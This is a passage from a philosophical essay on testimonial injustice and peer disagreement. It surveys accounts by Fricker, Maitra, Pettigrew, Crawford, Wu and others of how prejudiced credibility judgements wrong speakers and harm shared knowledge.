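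Maitra thinks this test is too narrow. Her character David believes that Black people are lazy, because most of the Black residents of his building are unemployed. He would change his mind if he met his other Black neighbours, but he dislikes Black people and avoids them. He therefore avoids counter-evidence rather than resisting it. If injustice required resistance to evidence, people could avoid committing it by staying ignorant. This is a good reason to measure a ranking against the available evidence, including what a person could easily have found out. Lackey also describes prejudice more broadly than Fricker does, as a failure to respond properly to evidence.

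Another of Maitra's examples has no prejudiced hearer. Simon and Arthur live in a racially segregated society where Black people get such poor schooling that few can do accounts. Arthur, who is Black, has taught himself and applies to do Simon's accounts. Simon relies on the stereotype that Black people can't do accounts, which is reliable in their society, and turns him down without trying him out. Fricker treats reliance on a reliable stereotype as bad luck for the exceptions, not an injustice, because otherwise it would be too easy to commit an injustice. Maitra replies that Arthur suffers the same harms as Fricker's victims, and that this is some reason to think he suffers the same wrong.

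By the definition above, Simon wrongs Arthur if he could easily have tested him. In that case, the prejudice is in the institutions that kept Arthur's group uneducated, and Simon contributes by refusing to look further. This doesn't make injustice as easy to commit as Fricker feared, because a person who has no practical way of learning more does nothing wrong.

Perrine argues in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* that testimonial injustice doesn't depend on the hearer's attitudes. People can harm others without thinking badly of them, as when a doctor accidentally gives a patient a drug she is allergic to. Perrine proposes that people suffer testimonial injustice when something interferes in an important way with their capacity to give knowledge, for example when a government denies them schooling or a doctor never lets them finish a sentence. Disbelief alone doesn't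 interfere with this capacity, since the speaker still has the knowledge and has communicated it.

If Perrine is right, a status injustice is an epistemic injustice only when it has further effects, such as leading the person to keep quiet. But the doctor example shows only that *harm* does not require a bad attitude. Crawford distinguishes harming someone, which is setting back her interests, from wronging her, which is treating her in a way she has a right not to be treated. Perrine follows Fricker in explaining injustice through harm, but J3 is a claim about wrongs.

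### Blame and single occasions

Greenleaf may not be to blame for his view of women, which his society taught him. Maitra notes that Fricker thinks he commits a testimonial injustice without being at fault for failing to see through that view. The careless web searcher is at fault but commits no testimonial injustice. So Fricker's test depends on where the error comes from, not on how blameworthy the person is. In later work, Fricker also makes the absence of deliberate manipulation part of the definition. A man who privately thinks his rival is right, and talks her down to win, does something nasty, but it isn't testimonial injustice by this definition because he hasn't misjudged her.

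An injustice can still be worse when the person who commits it is to blame. *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?* (Byskov, 2020) describes a recruiter who learns from an online test that he is biased against Muslim applicants. He could remove the names from applications before reading them but doesn't bother. He has less excuse than someone who doesn't know about their bias.

Sometimes no individual does the misjudging. Fricker imagines a society in which everyone understands that a woman should never set her word against a man's. Marge would then keep her suspicions to herself, and Greenleaf would silence her simply by being a man. There would be no open disagreement and nobody would rank her view, so this isn't a status injustice as defined here. It may be worse, because nobody would hear her view at all.

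A single misjudgement might also seem too small to count as an injustice. Perrine lists five cases in which a hearer's prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. In the first and mildest, the hearer believes her, but less readily. In the second, he disbelieves her, but she never finds out. In the third, she notices his disbelief but not the reason for it. In the fourth, she recognises the prejudice and shrugs it off. In the fifth, she begins to doubt her own competence. Perrine finds it plausible that the prejudice harms the speaker as a giver of knowledge in the fifth case, but not at all in the first.

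A single prejudiced misjudgement can wrong someone even if it causes no harm. Pettigrew describes a police officer who disbelieves a woman's report that her husband threatened her, because he thinks women overreact. He sends a patrol anyway, since the rules require it and he fears getting caught. She gets the same response a fair officer would have given her, but he has still wronged her. Prejudice that follows someone through school, work and the courts does far more damage, and Fricker treats that kind as central.

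### Byskov's five conditions

Byskov gives five conditions for when unfavourable treatment of a knower amounts to an injustice. One of Davis's examples, which she says are not hypothetical, is a good test for them. Lina, a student, is the only woman and the only person of colour in a discussion group trying to work out what a philosopher meant. She suggests several times that they turn to page 45. The others ignore her, until one replies that they shouldn't read too much into any single passage. After nearly ten more minutes without progress, a white male student says he has found something important on page 45, and everyone turns to it.

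| Condition | What it requires | Lina's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantage | The treatment leaves her worse off as a knower, or socially or economically | She loses the credit and stops taking part |
| Prejudice | The judgement of her rests on a prejudice | Probable, since the same suggestion succeeded when a white man made it |
| Stakeholder | The decision affects her | Yes, modestly, since she is there to learn from the discussion |
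| Epistemic | She has relevant knowledge | Yes, she had already marked the passage |
| Social justice | She also suffers from other social injustices | Probable, given the position of women of colour in philosophy |

The prejudice condition is the least certain. The group was stuck by the time the second student spoke, and may have been more willing to try any suggestion. To rule this out, one would need to see how the group responded when he suggested a page first and she did so second.

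Byskov words each condition as a requirement, but later says that the conditions form a sliding scale, with a greater injustice when more of them are met. The scale is more plausible. He argues that you may ignore an accountant neighbour's tax advice because your tax return doesn't affect him. That seems right if you prefer to do your taxes yourself. But if you ignore him because he is Black, his lack of a stake in your taxes is a poor defence.

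The social justice condition raises a similar problem. Byskov thinks that an Ivy League graduate whom people disbelieve on one occasion suffers no epistemic injustice, since he gets more than his share of credibility everywhere else. But if his colleagues rank him below his competence on housing policy only because he grew up rich, they make the same kind of mistake as Lina's group. His advantages make the injustice much less serious, but the ranking is still unfair.

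### An accurate stereotype about age

Suppose an eighty-year-old woman and her new carer, who is thirty, disagree about whether the woman has taken her morning tablets. Suppose also that people of eighty misremember such things more often than people of thirty. If the carer knows nothing else about the woman's memory, she is following the evidence when she trusts it a little less than her own. This isn't a status injustice, even if the woman's memory is excellent.

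But the pill box is on the table. If the carer assumes old people are confused and so doesn't look in it, she is like Maitra's David, who avoided the evidence. If she looks, finds today's compartment empty and still won't believe the woman, her view of old people is a prejudice even in Fricker's strict sense.

How carefully the carer should check depends on what is at stake. Maitra compares two people whose shyness makes them seem shifty, one explaining to a neighbour why he missed lunch and the other reporting a rape to the police. Even if people who seem shifty are usually lying, a police officer who dismisses the victim without checking further wrongs her, while a neighbour who dismisses the excuse probably does nothing wrong. A second dose of some medicines is dangerous, so the carer's situation is closer to the police officer's.

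The stereotype that children know less than adults is accurate on so many subjects that adults easily apply it where it isn't. A nine-year-old usually knows less arithmetic than her teacher, but she may know more about who started a fight that only she saw.

Age also differs from race in Arthur's society. His group's low average comes from unjust schooling, so an employer who relies on it adds to an existing injustice. Children know less mainly because they have had less time to learn, and every adult has been a child. An age ranking therefore doesn't keep the same people at the bottom for life. But this does little to help the woman of eighty, who can't now use the credibility she had at forty.

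### Cancelling prejudices, overrating and unwelcome topics

Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, describes Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent acquired at Eton and Oxford. Kelly's colleague Alex is prejudiced against Black people and in favour of upper-class people. The two prejudices are equally strong, so Alex gives Kelly exactly the credibility that the evidence warrants. Luzzi argues that Kelly still suffers a testimonial injustice, because it is enough that prejudice shaped the judgement. The second prejudice doesn't cancel the wrong done by the first, and Kelly wasn't saved by luck, because another of Alex's moral flaws raised Alex's opinion of Kelly.

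Alex certainly reasons badly, and Luzzi may be right that this wrongs Kelly. It isn't a status injustice, because Alex ranks Kelly correctly, but the correct ranking is fragile. If Kelly made the same point in a memo, Alex would still know that Kelly is Black but wouldn't hear the accent, and would probably do Kelly a status injustice.

Fricker doesn't generally count a credibility excess as a testimonial injustice. José Medina objects that when people give a privileged group too much credibility, they usually give others too little. In a disagreement between two people, this happens automatically, as it did on Lackey's research team, so the injustice is to the person given too little credibility.

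Davis argued in an earlier paper that excess credibility can also wrong the person who receives it. In her example, classmates trust an Asian-American student's answer to a hard maths problem because they think Asian-Americans are good at maths. Davis says that they treat the student as interchangeable with anyone else of the same group. Crawford isn't sure that this is always wrong, since someone who wants to know what military life is like for women may reasonably ask any servicewoman. Crawford thinks the problem is instead that people who accept the student's answer uncritically don't hold the student accountable for the reasons behind it. Perrine adds that a student who isn't especially good at maths may fail to meet the expectation and lose confidence. These are real complaints, but the overrated student hasn't been ranked lower than the evidence warrants.

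A listener may also dismiss a view because of its topic. Davis imagines a group of doctors talking at a conference. Preston starts to report what he has learned about fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and James cuts him off, saying that the patients are women who want attention. Davis calls this content-based testimonial injustice, because James dismisses the report for a subject he associates with women, not for anything about Preston. It therefore isn't a status injustice against Preston. The main victims are the patients, whose illness the doctors might have come to understand better. Content-based and status injustice can also occur together, as Davis thinks may have happened when another student mocked Lina for raising animal ethics and then became a vegan after a man raised the same subject.

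### What the wrong consists in

According to J3, a status injustice wrongs someone as an epistemic subject, but philosophers disagree about how. Fricker argues that testimonial injustice reduces a person from an informant, who tells you something as a partner in finding out, to a mere source of information, such as a felled tree whose rings show its age. She calls this epistemic objectification and compares it to treating people merely as means, which Kant condemned.

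This doesn't describe Greenleaf well. As Pettigrew points out, if he had used Marge even as a source of information, he would have come to suspect Ripley. Crawford adds that the same stereotype can raise a woman's standing on one subject and lower it on another, since people who credit her with insight into feelings may doubt her cool judgement for that very reason. They still regard her as a knower. Nor is a low ranking objectifying in itself, since if Elspeth really were as bad at directions as Cal thinks, he could judge her correctly without treating her as an object.

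Gaile Pohlhaus proposes that the hearer does treat the speaker as a subject, but only as one who can confirm the hearer's view of the world. On Pettigrew's reading, this fits Greenleaf, who has trusted Ripley with money and would have to admit to being a bad judge of character if he believed the speaker. It doesn't fit Cal, who has no stake in where the station is and just thinks women are bad at directions.

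Crawford starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. If everyone followed a principle that let hearers give women too little credibility out of prejudice, women could not fully take part in giving and receiving reasons, which Fricker thinks people need to settle their beliefs and form a stable sense of who they are. Forbidding such prejudice would take Greenleaf some mental effort, but his burden is much lighter than Marge's, so she can reasonably reject the principle and he can't justify his response to her. Crawford calls this a failure of mutual recognition, because he denies her an equal say in the terms on which they exchange views.

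This account explains why a single dismissal is enough for an injustice. Fricker admits that it would be melodramatic to say that one dismissal stunts anyone's identity, but Crawford only needs to claim that the principle behind the dismissal would stunt identities if people generally followed it. The account can also deal with Zara's case, since a duty to assess every article fairly would be a heavy burden. However, it assumes that people need others to take them seriously in order to form an identity, which is harder to believe when the disagreement is about the location of a railway station.

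Pettigrew asks how a judgement can wrong someone when nobody gets less credibility than the evidence permits. Suppose Cal's evidence is messy and allows any confidence in a stranger's directions between 80 and 90 per cent. He is always 81 per cent confident in women's directions and 89 per cent confident in men's. Each figure is permissible, but he seems to wrong the women. The fault lies in the inequality and not in giving women less than the maximum, because there would be nothing wrong with giving everyone 87. If a man and a woman pointed in opposite directions, Cal would favour the man by nearly two to one with no evidence that he was the better guide.

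This example also shows a gap in the definition of status injustice. Each of Cal's two figures is within the range his evidence allows, so it is unclear whether he ranks the woman lower than the evidence warrants. The definition should count him as doing so, since nothing in his evidence supports placing her below the man.

Pettigrew explains the inequality by adapting a proposal by Rachel Fraser. On this proposal, justice requires people to meet as equals, and someone who relies on the assumption that women are worse judges helps to maintain a hierarchy that prevents this. Pettigrew adds that the assumption must be unwarranted, because some people have earned a low opinion. Cal wrongs Elspeth the mountaineer even though he treats her as his superior, and Pettigrew's explanation is that Cal makes it harder for *other* people to meet as equals. For example, when a male and a female scientist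 present their findings to an audience that knows nothing else about them, the assumption that women are worse judges leads the audience to trust the man more.

Under this theory, the jury's treatment of Tom Robinson is no longer an epistemic injustice. Pettigrew thinks the jurors needn't have believed that Black men are less honest than other defendants. They believed that Black men were likely to be rapists, which is a moral prejudice, not one about knowledge. Many philosophers will see this as a reason to reject the theory, since Robinson's trial was one of the two cases Fricker used to introduce the idea of epistemic injustice.

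Elspeth is the one with a complaint against Cal, so it is also odd to explain the wrong to her by what happens to other people. This difficulty mostly disappears in a status injustice, because the woman whom someone ranks too low is one of the two people who should have met as equals, like the female scientist in front of the audience. Pettigrew's theory therefore supports J3 better than it explains some of the cases he designed it for.

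## The harms to people and to shared knowledge

Pettigrew's police officer wronged the woman he disbelieved, but he sent the patrol anyway and left her no worse off. Many status injustices do cause harm. Barker, Crerar and Goetze observe in *Harms and wrongs in epistemic practice* that when people's ways of sharing knowledge break down, the damage is often social, moral and political as well as epistemic. One kind of harm can occur without the others. A woman may lose her influence at work but keep her self-respect, or keep both while her colleagues miss what she could have taught them.

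### Loss of standing

The law professor Meera Deo studied US legal academia, with a core sample that included almost a tenth of the country's law professors who are women of colour. One participant had counted more than ten times when she made a suggestion at a faculty meeting and nobody responded until a man repeated it. Wu and Zollman note in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that the pattern is familiar enough to have a name, "hepeating".

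Each episode seems minor, but the effects can build up. The man gets the credit, colleagues consult him next time, and the woman has fewer chances to show what she knows. The participant did the counting, and the count doesn't show how often men were ignored in the same meetings. Still, ten such episodes are harder to explain by chance than the one with Lina and page 45.

People can also lose their say in political decisions. In *Epistemic Injustice in the Political Domain*, Liveriero argues that a legitimate democracy treats its citizens as co-authors of its decisions. This requires citizens to presume one another competent to judge public questions, and everyone above a minimum level of ability is equally entitled to that presumption. Citizens can still appoint experts for technical matters, through procedures open to public scrutiny. But if Liveriero is right, ignoring a voter's opinion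 on taxes harms that voter even when she knows less about taxes than her neighbours.

Liveriero thinks gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral districts so that some people's votes have less effect, excludes these citizens from a community of mutual trust. This seems right when the politicians consider them unfit to decide. But a party may also redraw a district because it expects well-informed voters to reject it, and those voters lose power although nobody has misjudged their competence.

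Letting people take part doesn't always give them influence. Medina (2022) argues in *Group agential epistemic injustice* that others can include a marginalized group and still neutralize its contribution by how they respond. A council might invite disabled residents to comment on a new station, thank them, and then treat only the engineers' comments as evidence.

### Decisions that go wrong

Practical harm occurs when people act on the worse judgement. Suppose a male doctor and a female doctor disagree about whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, as half of such scans do. He sees no bleed and is right 80 per cent of the time. She sees one and is right 90 per cent of the time, but the head of department thinks she is right only 60 per cent of the time. After hearing both opinions, the head of department therefore puts the chance of a bleed at 27 per cent, when it should be 69 per cent.

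If missing a bleed is twice as bad as operating needlessly, he should operate whenever the probability of a bleed is above one in three. His prejudice has lowered his estimate below that, so he leaves the patient untreated when he should operate. If missing a bleed were three times as bad, the threshold would be one in four, and he would operate despite his prejudice. The same misjudgement can kill a patient or change nothing, depending on how close the decision is. A good record of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a department ranks its staff fairly.

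In law, the person who is disbelieved may be the one harmed. Matthew Congdon discusses Mr B, a Bosnian citizen whom the United States held at Guantanamo for seven years without charge. Because he was a Muslim, his captors refused to believe that he knew nothing about a bomb plot. Like the jurors who disbelieved Tom Robinson, they doubted his honesty rather than his competence, since he was plainly the best judge of what he knew. Wu and Zollman cite research which found that courts give less weight to testimony from people of colour.

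Sometimes the prejudiced person suffers the practical harm, even though someone else suffers the injustice. In one of Wanderer's cases, a swimmer does a lifeguard an injustice by ignoring a shark warning out of prejudice, and a shark kills the swimmer.

### Self-respect and equal relations

John Rawls thought that people need self-respect to believe their plans are worth carrying out, and that self-respect normally depends on respect from others. He therefore counted the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes fairly. Liveriero's *The Social Bases of Self-Respect. Political Equality and Epistemic Injustice* (2019) develops this idea using Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which is owed equally to everyone as a person, and appraisal respect, which depends on someone's conduct and achievements.

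Judging someone's competence is a form of appraisal, and a low but fair judgement is compatible with full recognition respect. Prejudice threatens both fair appraisal and recognition respect. If a man's view of women determines how good a judge he thinks a female colleague is, she can't improve his opinion by being right, and he isn't treating her as someone entitled to a fair assessment.

A woman of colour in Deo's study said that she always agreed to requests from her university's administration, even unreasonable ones, because she feared that refusing would hurt her career. She may have thought well of her own judgement, but she couldn't disagree with the administrators as safely as they could disagree with her. People can thus lose equal relations with others without losing self-respect, much as the French cashiers kept their confidence under prejudiced managers.

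Liveriero adds that established majorities have usually shaped the norms of public life to suit themselves. They tend to see a request to change those norms as a demand for special treatment. This makes the inequality hard to challenge, because people think less of those who challenge it.

### Whether a confident victim loses knowledge

According to Fricker, the primary harm of testimonial injustice is that the hearer wrongs the speaker in her capacity to give knowledge. This harm is part of the injustice itself, while secondary harms are its effects. Secondary harms can be practical, such as a lost job, or epistemic. After one dismissal, a speaker may lose so much confidence in a belief that she no longer knows it to be true. Years of dismissal can wear down her self-trust and hold back her education.

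Gloria Origgi and Serena Ciranna object that a speaker who knows the truth still knows it when nobody believes her. If you know that you didn't steal a bottle of wine, other people's suspicions don't take away that knowledge. The hearer ends up with less knowledge than he could have had. Fricker can answer that the primary harm still occurs, but this leaves the victim's loss of knowledge dependent on how she reacts.

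Manuel Almagro, Llanos Navarro and Manuel de Pinedo consider this answer too weak because it allows people to blame a victim for lacking self-confidence if she gives up her belief, and for ignoring other opinions if she keeps it. They argue instead that being a knower depends on being recognized as one, so the primary and secondary harms are two aspects of the same injustice.

The argument starts from Robert Brandom's account of what people do when they say that someone knows something. If you say that Ana knows the bridge is closed, you attribute a belief to her, treat her as entitled to it, and commit yourself to its truth. This grants her a status that she can't simply grant herself, because from the inside knowledge feels no different from mere belief. She needs other people to confirm and correct her.

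Almagro and his colleagues then imagine a person whose claims everyone always rejects. They think she would eventually be unable to tell what is correct from what only seems correct to her. Real victims can withstand a dismissal only because other people have believed them at other times. Having knowledge is therefore more like being able to do certain things, above all to give testimony that others can recognize, than like owning a house, which you can do without being allowed to sell it.

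This argument supports the claim that nobody could become a knower without any recognition, but it doesn't show that Greenleaf takes away Marge's knowledge by dismissing her. The three philosophers accept that a particular victim may keep her knowledge, because a properly placed community would recognize it. But if it is enough that such a community *would* recognize her, then the actual community's refusal doesn't deprive her of knowledge, and the objection still holds for single beliefs.

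Their argument is more convincing about the effects on the rest of a person's knowledge. People test their ideas against other people's criticism, and someone who is ignored gets less of it. Friends who share her outlook may believe her but are less likely to notice her mistakes. Some positions in which people learn a great deal are also open only to those an elite already accepts as knowers. Marge may be certain about Ripley and still learn less over her lifetime because men like Greenleaf won't argue with her seriously.

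### Observers who see a false tie

Observers can lose knowledge even if they don't underrate anyone. Suppose Beth is right about 90 per cent of letters and a new archivist, Carl, is right about 60 per cent. When they disagree, Beth's answer warrants a credence of about 0.86. An observer who judges Beth correctly but overrates Carl at 90 per cent will give each answer a credence of 0.50. If a stereotype makes Carl look like an expert, everyone who shares it will suspend judgement, even though the evidence strongly favours Beth's answer.

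Gerken points out that the loss can spread when other beliefs depend on the disputed claim. For example, if a misleading disagreement between apparent experts concerns whether scientific models are the best source on the climate, anyone who thinks the two sides are equally credible has a reason to doubt everything they believe based on those models. Journalists can create this impression by reporting opposing hypotheses without favouring either. Gerken agrees with critics that such balanced reporting does more harm than good when one side is much better placed to know.

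People who accept an expert's word without being able to assess it are especially vulnerable when someone contradicts the expert, because they have nothing else to rely on. Gerken even thinks that a completely unreasonable contradiction can defeat the support that the expert's word gives their beliefs. That is plausible when listeners can't tell that the contradiction is unreasonable, but less plausible when they can.

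None of this shows that communities would be better off with less disagreement. Gerken makes no claim about whether the benefits of disagreement outweigh its costs, and opposes restricting discussion to the epistemically privileged. The false tie came from overrating Carl, and observers could remove it by judging him correctly while still letting him speak.

### What speakers leave out

Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) examines how listeners silence speakers. A speaker depends on her audience to understand her and take her words as she means them. For Dotson, silencing occurs when hearers fail to meet this need because of harmful ignorance. An interview in The Feminist Wire gives her definitions of two forms. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to identify the speaker as a knower. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her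 own testimony to what her audience has shown it can handle.

Suppose a Black Dutch woman stays away from her office's St Nicholas party. In the Dutch tradition, the saint's helper is Black Pete, whom performers play with blackened faces, afro wigs and red lips. A colleague asks why she isn't coming. She has heard him laugh at complaints about Black Pete, so she says she is busy, and he concludes that the party bothers nobody.

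She is as confident in her view as before, although an onlooker might think otherwise. Her colleague doesn't know that they disagree, so he has lost a piece of evidence, and advice about how to respond to disagreement can't help him.

In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson classify smothering as a kind of paternalism because the speaker interferes with her listeners' inquiry for their benefit and without asking them. This fits a speaker who fears that her listeners would draw a harmful conclusion from what she said. It fits the woman at the office less well, because she is mainly protecting herself. Calling her paternalistic would also shift attention from the colleague whose laughter gave her a reason to keep quiet.

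### How disagreements become deeper

Many people speak out about Black Pete, yet the dispute has become one of the most bitter in the Netherlands. In a 2018 survey, 80 per cent of Dutch people did not consider the figure racist, and two-thirds thought there shouldn't even be a debate. Among Black people, 73 per cent felt hurt or discriminated against by it. T. J. Lagewaard uses this dispute, and the wider one about whether racism is a serious problem in the country, to argue that testimonial injustice deepens disagreement.

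Philosophers call a disagreement deep when the parties clash over basic principles for forming beliefs, such as which sources to trust. Lagewaard treats depth as a matter of degree. Someone can defend trust in geology by appealing to observation, but can defend trust in observation only by relying on observation, which is circular. The fewer steps it takes to reach a circular defence, the more fundamental the principle and the deeper the disagreement.

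Lagewaard argues that people who experience racism can offer important evidence about it through their testimony, a claim that standpoint theorists also defend. Prejudice leads many other people to give this testimony too little weight. As a result, Lagewaard thinks, the two sides disagree both about racism and about whether firsthand testimony is good evidence of it. This makes the dispute deep, because it is hard to defend the value of such testimony to a doubter without relying on testimony of the same kind.

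A lack of shared concepts makes this worse. Philomena Essed introduced the idea of "everyday racism" to Dutch debates for the many small slights, such as surprised praise for someone's good Dutch, that together marginalize people. A listener who doesn't know the concept may find a complaint about such a slight senseless and conclude that the speaker is unreliable, so he won't learn the concept from her. According to myScience's *Divided We Stand*, Lagewaard regards epistemic injustice as a key obstacle in deep disagreements, which also include disputes about religion and immigration.

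Aidan McGlynn denies that discounting people's testimony implies disagreeing with them about principles. On Fricker's account, prejudice often affects people without their knowledge and against their sincere beliefs. A white Dutch man may agree that victims of racism are important witnesses to it, yet find each one he meets oversensitive. He accepts the same principle as they do but fails to live up to it. Lagewaard allows that people may reject a principle only implicitly, or reject only its application to the case. McGlynn replies that failing to live up to a principle you accept isn't a way of rejecting it.

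McGlynn nevertheless keeps Lagewaard's conclusion by broadening the definition of deep disagreement to include this dispute, since the man's prejudice makes it about as hard to settle as if he had rejected the principle. This seems to imply that a disagreement with someone drunk or tired can also be deep. McGlynn accepts that it can be, slightly, but considers this prejudice different in kind because it discredits the very people whose testimony could best settle the question, while drunkenness can spoil any argument. The depth may also be hidden, so the parties seem to be having the ordinary, productive kind of debate that democracies rely on.

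McGlynn's criticism is sound, and it matters in practice because someone who rejects the principle needs an argument for it, while someone who accepts it needs to see that he is breaking it. Neither philosopher shows which kind of person is more common. Some evidence in the dispute about racism also doesn't depend on anyone's testimony about their own experience. In one Dutch study, employers were less likely to interview applicants with foreign-sounding names than equally qualified applicants with Dutch names, even when the applicants with Dutch names had a criminal record.

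### A model of one-sided listening

It is hard to measure what a whole community loses when one group ignores another, because so many other things affect what people know. *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (Wu 2022) therefore uses computer simulations, in which inquirers compare two options, such as an old drug and a new one. They all know that the old one, A, works half the time. The new one, B, works slightly more often than that, but for all they know it might work slightly less often.

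Each inquirer starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B and the others try A. They then share their results and update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence given new evidence. Members of the marginalized group use everyone's results, but members of the dominant group use only their own group's.

A promising option can easily disappear. Suppose B works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and an inquirer with a credence of 0.55 tries it once without success. Her new credence is

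(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45.

She therefore switches to A, which gives her no evidence about B. She will never discover her mistake unless someone she listens to is still trying B.

Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 inquirers. The marginalized group found the truth more often than the dominant group, and sooner. If the dominant group settles on the correct option, B, it keeps producing results that persuade the marginalized group too. But if only the marginalized group settles on B, the dominant group ignores that group's results and stays wrong.

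More surprisingly, the marginalized group also did better than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except on some very easy problems. When all inquirers share all their results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop B at once. The dominant group reacts more slowly because it hears less, so some of its members keep trying B, and the marginalized group learns from them. The dominant group found the truth less often than the community with full sharing. The two groups together also succeeded less often than that community, and took longer.

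These results depend on how much the dominant group discounts the other group's evidence. When it discounts that evidence without ignoring it completely, both groups always end up with the same belief, though the marginalized group gets there sooner. The community is still slower than one with full sharing, but it isn't reliably less accurate. In another version, not everyone is linked, and two inquirers are more likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. Marginalized inquirers still find the truth more often than dominant ones, even with fewer sources, but they often take longer.

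Wu and Zollman agree that the marginalized group must have access to the dominant group's evidence. If a society shuts the marginalized group out of schools and laboratories, the model gives no reason to expect that group to have an advantage. They also deny that the benefit could justify the injustice, since a community can keep testing several options in other ways. The results stay the same if marginalized inquirers withhold their evidence, so in the model, smothering harms the dominant group as much as ignoring marginalized inquirers does.

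Being ignored never makes the simulated inquirers doubt themselves, and each one chooses freely between A and B. If the dominant group in a hospital chose everyone's drugs, patients could keep receiving A long after the marginalized doctors had learned that B was better.

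## Whether the prejudiced party can be rational

The dominant inquirers in Wu's simulations ignore good evidence because they are programmed to. But people who dismiss a colleague out of prejudice usually think they have a reason, since she seems to them to know less than they do. If what people should believe depends on how things seem to them, these prejudiced people may be responding to the disagreement as they should.

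### The scientists and the expert child

Miragoli and Simion imagine a conference at which a group of male scientists reports that the rate of Arctic ice melt has halved in the past year. In the question period, a group of women points out that this result does not account for a study they have published, which supports the opposite conclusion. The women are right, but the men disregard their study solely because an all-female group produced it.

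The two philosophers argue that standard theories can't explain what the men do wrong. Most of these theories are internalist, meaning they ask what it is rational to believe given only the reasons you can find by reflection. On this approach, "peer" has to mean someone who seems to you to be a peer. Expert Child, the case of the well-read six-year-old, shows why. The parent has no way of knowing that the child is a peer on the theory of knowledge. If the child's actual competence counted, conciliationists would have to call the parent irrational for not taking the child's view seriously, which seems wrong.

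But the women don't seem to the men to be peers either, so by this standard the case isn't a peer disagreement at all. Miragoli and Simion infer that if the steadfast view lets you keep your belief against a peer, it certainly lets you keep it against someone who seems to be your inferior, so the men may keep theirs. Conciliationism leaves open what you should do when someone doesn't seem to be a peer, so it doesn't settle whether the men may keep their belief.

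Miragoli and Simion conclude that a good theory must meet two constraints. Under the Peerhood Constraint, it must be able to count minority and oppressed groups as peers when they are peers. Under the Normative Constraint, it must give grounds for saying that the prejudiced group believes something it shouldn't.

A second case shows that the first constraint is harder to meet than it looks. A committee of white Christian teachers decides that a school should serve pork on Wednesdays and ignores the complaints that several Muslim families send separately. If a group's belief is just the sum of its members' beliefs, a small group starts at a disadvantage, because four reliable witnesses normally outweigh one. If a group has a belief only when its members agree to adopt it together, the families have no group belief, because they never agreed to one.

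Miragoli and Simion's solution is functionalism about group belief, on which a group's belief is whatever plays the role of a belief for that group. Processes such as perception and reflection produce it, and it leads to typical behaviour. Different kinds of groups can fill this role in different ways, so a loose collection of parents can disagree, as a group, with an organised committee. This keeps a minority from losing merely because it is small. The number of people who hold a view should still count for something when many of them reached it independently.

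To meet the second constraint, they give up internalism. They think the function of inquiry is to produce knowledge, and that a disagreement is a move in an inquiry. They conclude that you should conciliate if the other party's belief is closer to knowledge than yours, and hold firm if it is further away. This rule is externalist because it depends on facts you may be unable to detect. The women's belief is closer to knowledge, so the men should move towards it, regardless of how the women seem to them.

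The rule gives the right answer about the scientists, but for a reason that has little to do with prejudice. Suppose the women's study had contained an error nobody had noticed, and the men's result had been correct. The men's belief might then have been closer to knowledge, and the rule would have allowed them to hold firm, although they had dismissed the women for the same bad reason. Under the rule, the parent should also conciliate if the child has the better-supported view of the disputed principle, just as the men should. So the rule doesn't distinguish an innocent mistake from a prejudiced one.

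Miragoli and Simion could answer that innocence is a matter of blame, and that their rule concerns only which belief is better. That answer is consistent, but it does not explain what is wrong with ignoring a study because women wrote it.

### What the older theories can reply

The older theories give more grounds for criticizing the scientists than Miragoli and Simion allow. The women offer data as well as an opinion, and someone can be steadfast about opinions without thinking that scientists are free to ignore data. Elga describes a right-reasons view, which he finds in Kelly's early work, on which what you should believe depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence, including the women's study, counts against the men's result, the men should give it up whatever they think of the women.

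Conciliationists also have an answer. Elga extends his equal weight view to superiors and inferiors. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you were, before thinking about the question, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. The men expected the women to be wrong in any such dispute, so Elga's rule wrongly implies that they should stay confident. As with the two archivists, this is because the rule works from the ratings people already have.

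Christensen closes this gap by proposing, roughly, that you should move towards an opponent to the extent that you have strong evidence, independent of the dispute, that she is sincere, that she is well informed, and that she has probably reasoned correctly. A low opinion of her doesn't excuse you from moving if your evidence supports a higher one. In the later *Formulating Independence*, he likewise asks how reliable it would be *rational* for you to think you are, which may differ from how reliable you actually think you are.

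The men know that the women work in their field and have published on this question. This is evidence that the women are roughly their peers, and the men have no counterevidence, only prejudice. So they should conciliate. They are also irrational by an internalist standard, since they could discover by reflection that they have no evidence for ranking the women lower.

Christensen's approach gives the right answer about the parent too, because most six-year-olds know nothing about the theory of knowledge and the parent has no sign that this one does. It therefore separates the two cases better than the externalist rule does. But its answer depends entirely on the prejudiced person's evidence, and other men might have plenty of misleading evidence about women.

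### Whether independence keeps prejudice out

The independence principle permits the men's low opinion of women scientists, just as it permitted Greenleaf's opinion of women, because the men's opinion involves no reasoning about ice. Only Christensen's further requirement that the evidence support the ranking could exclude it.

The principle constrains the men more when the ranking itself is in dispute. Suppose one of the women tells the men that they would have read the study if men had written it. The two groups now also disagree about whether the women's judgement deserves as much weight as the men's. Under the principle, the men may not use the reasoning behind their ranking to assess her opinion on this second question, so they can't dismiss it on the ground that women are poor judges.

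One of Christensen's examples works in a similar way. Someone compares several CVs and concludes that one man is slightly better than one woman, but then gets evidence that he is likely to overrate men's CVs. He shouldn't reassure himself by arguing that his judgement was sound because the CVs favour the man, even if they do.

How far the men should move also depends on who has to prove what. Christensen considers two principles:

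- **A.** You should revise your belief insofar as your independent assessment *fails* to give you good reason to think that you are better placed than your opponent.
- **B.** You should revise your belief insofar as your independent assessment *gives* you good reason to think that your opponent is as well placed as you are.

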